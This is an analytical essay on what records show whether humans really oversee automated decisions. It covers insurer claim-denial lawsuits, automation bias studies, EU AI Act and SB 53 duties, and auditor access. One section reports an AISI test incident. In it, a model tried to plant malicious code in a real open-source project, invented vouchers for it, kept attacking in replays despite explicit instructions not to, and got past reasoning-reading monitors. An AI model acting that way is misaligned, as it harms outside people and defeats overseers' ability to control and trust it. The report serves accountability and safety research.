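In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported how the American health insurer Cigna used a program called PxDx to refuse claims. The program flagged a claim when the treatment did not match a diagnosis for which Cigna would pay, and a Cigna doctor then signed the refusal. Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said that the program only matched billing codes and did not use AI.

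The average must be interpreted carefully because doctors could sign refusals in batches. A doctor who spent a minute looking down a list of 50 claims and then clicked once would average 1.2 seconds per claim, and so would one who clicked 50 times in the same time without looking. But neither could have read 50 patients' files. Patients sued in July 2023, alleging that California law required Cigna to examine each claim individually, according to Hilton in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Judge Dale Drozd rejected some of their legal claims but let them amend the complaint.

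The case has not yet produced an answer. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed March 2027 for finishing their written arguments on whether the patients may sue on behalf of everyone affected. A parallel case over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

### What UnitedHealth had to hand over

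The court in a second insurance case went further in identifying which records matter. Patients allege that UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict to refuse care after hospital stays, although it had promised in its insurance documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. In March 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled on which documents the patients could see. The table gives the main results from its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026).

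| UnitedHealth had to produce | It could withhold |
|---|---|
| Documents on how nH Predict works, its goals, and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions | The program's source code, data, rules and medical guidelines |
| Its AI Review Board's papers on the program, and the members' names | Internal investigations of its other algorithms and AI tools |
| Evaluation, pay and discipline records of the staff who recommend care after hospital stays, from November 2017 | Disciplinary records of the subsidiary's other employees |
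| Policies and training for claims in skilled nursing facilities, from January 2017 | Policies for facilities where it does not use the program |

The court treated the dispute as one about people. The doctors' instructions and bonuses are better evidence of whether they made the decisions than the source code is. A doctor who loses pay for departing from the program's prediction has a reason to approve it that the logs won't show. The early dates also matter because the patients can now compare how staff worked before and after UnitedHealth began using the program in July 2019. The order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the change. That increase alone does not prove that staff stopped reviewing claims, since the company might previously have paid claims it should have refused.

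The order settles only what the patients may read, and the court has not yet decided whether UnitedHealth broke its promise. The *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) shows that in August 2026 the parties were still disputing whether the company could add a new defence more than a year after the deadline.

### Five better kinds of evidence

Suppose a city office in an EU country handles housing benefit claims. An AI system recommends granting or refusing each claim, and an official must approve the recommendation before it takes effect.

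The time an official spends on a file is the easiest thing to record. A file of 3,600 words takes about 15 minutes to read at 240 words a minute, so an official who approves it 40 seconds after opening it cannot have read it all. A long interval is much weaker evidence of reading, because the official may have been doing something else.

A record of the documents opened shows whether the official looked at the applicant's bank statement or only at the system's summary. Changes to the system's draft are better evidence of oversight, because an official who corrects a date or rewrites the reason for a refusal has engaged with the case. An unchanged draft doesn't prove a lack of oversight, since the draft may have been right.

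The rate at which officials disagree with the system is informative only alongside the system's error rate. If officials overturn 10 of 10,000 recommendations, the system may be very accurate, or the officials may not be reviewing its recommendations carefully. If an independent check of a random sample finds that 5 percent of the recommendations were wrong, the system made about 500 errors. Even if all 10 reversals were correct, the officials caught only about 2 percent of the errors.

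A court wants to know whether the reviewer would have noticed a mistake, and planted errors test this most directly. The office mixes invented claims containing known errors into the ordinary work and counts how many the officials catch. The sheriff's office that tested Draft One with planted errors used the same idea. The number of planted errors has to be fairly large. An official who catches 6 of 10 might have a true catch rate of about 26 to 88 percent, while catching 60 of 100 narrows the range to about 50 to 70 percent. A small office may therefore be able to measure its staff only as a group.

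### Experiments on automation bias

People tend to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it, which psychologists call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions while annotating data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort or when they thought well of AI. The first result matters for the design of office software. If approval takes one click but disagreement requires a form and a supervisor's signature, the design encourages officials to approve, and a court should ask to see the screens for both options.

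*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point with one from the general public. Participants identified something on their own, received AI advice, and could then change their answer. The researchers looked at cases where participants switched to match advice that contradicted their first answer, and counted switches to wrong advice as automation bias. The rate was 9.0 percent (143 instances) in one sample and 3.9 percent (20 instances) in the other. Because the rates differed so much between two groups doing the same task, an office cannot assume that a figure from someone else's experiment describes its own staff.

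Both percentages may also be too low for an office like the one above. Participants had committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a benefits official usually sees the recommendation first. The experiment also left out errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system did not point it out.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice to pathologists, favours a similar measure, which counts how often wrong advice overturns a correct first judgment. It also reports that earlier research disagrees on whether time pressure makes automation bias worse, and that the effect may depend on the task. So a heavy caseload can show that an official had no time to read the file, but it doesn't show that the official deferred to the system more than an unhurried colleague would have.

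*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, instead measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI's recommendation. That is a poor measure for a court to adopt, because if a system is right 95 percent of the time, a perfect reviewer will agree with it 95 percent of the time.

Reliance can also change over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study of Kentucky judges, who at first adjusted their decisions to a risk-scoring tool and then gradually returned to their old habits. Test results from the month an office installed its system may be weak evidence of how officials worked a year later.

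The experiments suggest an easy improvement. The software could hide its recommendation on, say, one claim in twenty until the official had entered a decision. The office would then have a continuing record of what its officials decide unaided and how often the system changes their minds. The researchers had to build a laboratory task to get this evidence.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits, and the duty starts on the same postponed dates as the logging duties. As far as is appropriate, the person overseeing the system must be able to:

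- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system safely.

The oversight measures may be part of the system or steps that the provider identifies for the deployer to carry out. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

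These duties concern what people are able to do. A provider can prove that it complied by producing a training manual and a working override button, but this doesn't show whether the official used either of them on a given day. Article 14 doesn't require the office to record how long officials spend on a case or how often they disagree with the system. Without such records, a general duty to oversee is much harder to enforce, and the office that would have to keep them might be embarrassed by what they show.

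The rule for remote biometric identification is stricter. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it, and the log must identify them. If each checker misses 30 percent of false matches and they work independently, together they will miss only 9 percent. If the second checker sees the first one's approval and follows it, they will miss close to 30 percent. In practice the figure will fall between the two, because people looking at the same blurred photograph tend to make the same mistake. Confirmations logged three seconds apart suggest that the second check added little. A system that hid the first answer from the second checker would provide better evidence of separate checks.

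The two-person check has a wide exception. EU or national law can waive it as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone being detained.

### The objection that this is surveillance

Recording every pause and click subjects staff to close monitoring. It may also fail to prove oversight, because people learn to produce the numbers their managers look for. An official who knows that managers check reading time can leave a file open without reading it, and one with a target for disagreeing with the AI system can overturn its decisions in a few harmless cases each week. Staff who feel watched may also stop making quick decisions that their experience justifies.

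Some of the best evidence avoids this problem because it concerns the employer. If an office gives each official 150 claims in a seven-and-a-half-hour shift, the work schedule proves that officials have an average of three minutes per claim, without anyone tracking their clicks. The schedule would also protect an official whom the office later blamed for a careless refusal.

The office could store records about individual staff, such as reading times and lists of opened documents, where managers can't see them, and unseal them only when somebody challenges a case. Staff would lose most of their reason to game these records if they were not used to decide pay or discipline. Planted errors are harder to game because officials can do well only by finding mistakes, which is the purpose of the job. But staff may learn to recognise the invented claims if whoever writes them is careless about names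 and addresses.

These replies do not fully answer the objection, because a manager who can unseal a record will sometimes want to. The monitoring still seems justified for decisions that can take away a person's home or liberty, but hard to justify for trivial ones.

### Developers' reports about their own models

The companies that build the most capable AI models keep oversight records too, including test results, monitoring alerts and incident reports. Two sets of rules now require some of these companies to report to a government.

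| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| First report of an incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| False statements | Illegal if materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk, unless made reasonably and in good faith | The Act penalises incorrect or misleading answers to the European Commission's requests for information |
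| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Keeping records | 5 years for anything the company redacts from its published safety documents | At least 5 years for incident records under the code |

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, also forbids the largest developers to make false statements about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The state's Attorney General can therefore take a company to court over a false claim about its oversight, although a $1 million penalty is small for a company with billions in revenue. The duty to keep redacted material for five years may be more useful to litigants, because it preserves the full text for a judge to order into evidence. The incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

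The EU code is voluntary, but the Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to document and report serious incidents. Penalties for false statements deter a company only if someone else can discover the truth, which is the argument for outside auditors.

### The promised auditors

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Donald Trump in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The auditors are therefore due before the standards. The accord is nonbinding,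 according to a Semafor report quoted in *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026).

How much a court could rely on such an audit will depend on what the auditor saw and was free to publish. Three engagements between Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, show how much these terms can vary. In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's own report, so the reviewers could test its reasoning but could not find anything the company had left out. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

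For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had much better access but less freedom to publish. It stated its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. METR had kept the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted. An outside reader must therefore take the conclusions largely on trust, although a judge could order Anthropic to produce the evidence under a confidentiality order.

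For an investigation into several security incidents, Anthropic agreed to give METR a wide range of transcripts and let its employees share confidential information with METR. This arrangement comes closest to what a court would want from an auditor. The accord's standards should specify which of these three arrangements counts as an audit.

### What transcripts and replays settled in the July 2026 incident

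The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models before and after release. In July 2026 it was running a security exercise in which models had to find protected data on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection open and switched off some of the models' safety filters. During one run, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to vouch for it. The project's maintainer refused the code.

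The transcripts were a good source for answering the factual questions. UK AISI ran the exercise 122 times and reviewed every run with software and human experts. Its *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, which is consistent with AISI's count. AISI also found no sign of real-world harm.

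The same transcripts show a failure of oversight. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. AISI was keeping a detailed record, but nobody was watching it, and the institute noticed the actions only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. It then stopped every run within an hour.

The transcripts did not show why the model had attacked real people. Its written reasoning often described the maintainer as part of the simulation, so the attack might have been an honest mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this with replays in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They condensed the transcript into a summary that stopped just before the model submitted the malicious code, added facts showing that the maintainer was a real outsider, and let the model continue with simulated tools. With 16 such additions, it continued the attack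 in every sample. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 samples.

Missing information therefore cannot be the whole explanation. When the researchers questioned the model separately, it often answered that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked anyway when they resumed the task. This kind of evidence has no equivalent in cases about people, because no court can return a witness to a past situation with one fact changed.

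Even with replays, Järviniemi and colleagues cannot verify the model's written reasoning or its answers, and they lack the training information that could explain its behaviour. Newer Claude models attacked less often but suspected more often that they were being tested, so the improvement may be partly due to better detection of tests.

Anthropic had a similar experience with four incidents in its own testing. In July 2026 it said that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. It later withdrew that explanation and said it should not have based such strong claims on the model's own statements. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had also missed the set containing the fourth incident. The company then tried newer monitoring software on the records. The monitors that read the model's reasoning would have passed the Mythos 5 incident because they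 relied on its conclusion that the targets were simulated. A log entry recording that an automated monitor found no problem therefore has the same weakness as an official's approval.

California's SB 53 would probably not have required anyone to report the AISI incident. The law covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their own developer to escape its controls, but the deception in this incident targeted outsiders and failed. The public knows about the incident because AISI chose to publish it.

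### A refusal of benefit, eighteen months later

A woman claims housing benefit just after receiving a single back payment of €2,400 from a former employer. The housing benefit office's AI system treats the payment as monthly income and recommends refusal. An official approves the recommendation 38 seconds after opening the file. Eighteen months later the woman challenges the refusal, and the court asks six questions. The office still has its records, although the AI Act only required it to keep the system's log for at least six months.

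| The court's question | Record that answers it | How the record could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| What did the system recommend, and from what data? | The full log entry, with the model version and inputs | It faithfully repeats "monthly income: €2,400", so the error looks like a fact |
| What did the official see? | The list of documents opened, and a saved copy of the screen design | The bank statement may have been open in another program; today's screens may differ from the old ones |
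| Did the official examine the claim? | Time spent, notes and changes | A pasted standard reason looks like a note; an idle screen looks like reading |
| Was the official free to disagree? | Caseload, training, bonus rules and reversal rates | The written policy may encourage disagreement while a manager discourages it |
| Would the office have caught this kind of error? | Results of planted errors, and earlier fault reports | The planted errors may have been easier, or staff may have known when the tests were running |
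| Is the record complete and unchanged? | Timestamps from an outside service, and records that someone else holds | The timestamps cover only what the office chose to log |

The fourth question follows the court order in the UnitedHealth case, which treated pay and discipline records as evidence of how people decided. The fifth depends on the office disclosing any similar errors it knew about, which the Post Office failed to do with Horizon. For the sixth, the woman's bank can show that the €2,400 arrived once, whatever the office's log contains.

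Suppose the records show that the official opened only the system's summary, had 150 claims that day, and worked in an office that caught 20 of 100 planted income errors. Together, these records make it very likely that the official failed to check the woman's income, though none of them proves it alone. The office's approval entry is almost no evidence to the contrary.

Suppose instead that the official opened the bank statement, spent six minutes on the file, and wrote "regular payments from employer". The woman would still be entitled to her benefit, because the note is wrong. But the court would be correcting a mistake that a person made after looking at the evidence, and it would have no reason to suspect that the office had refused other claims without reading the files.
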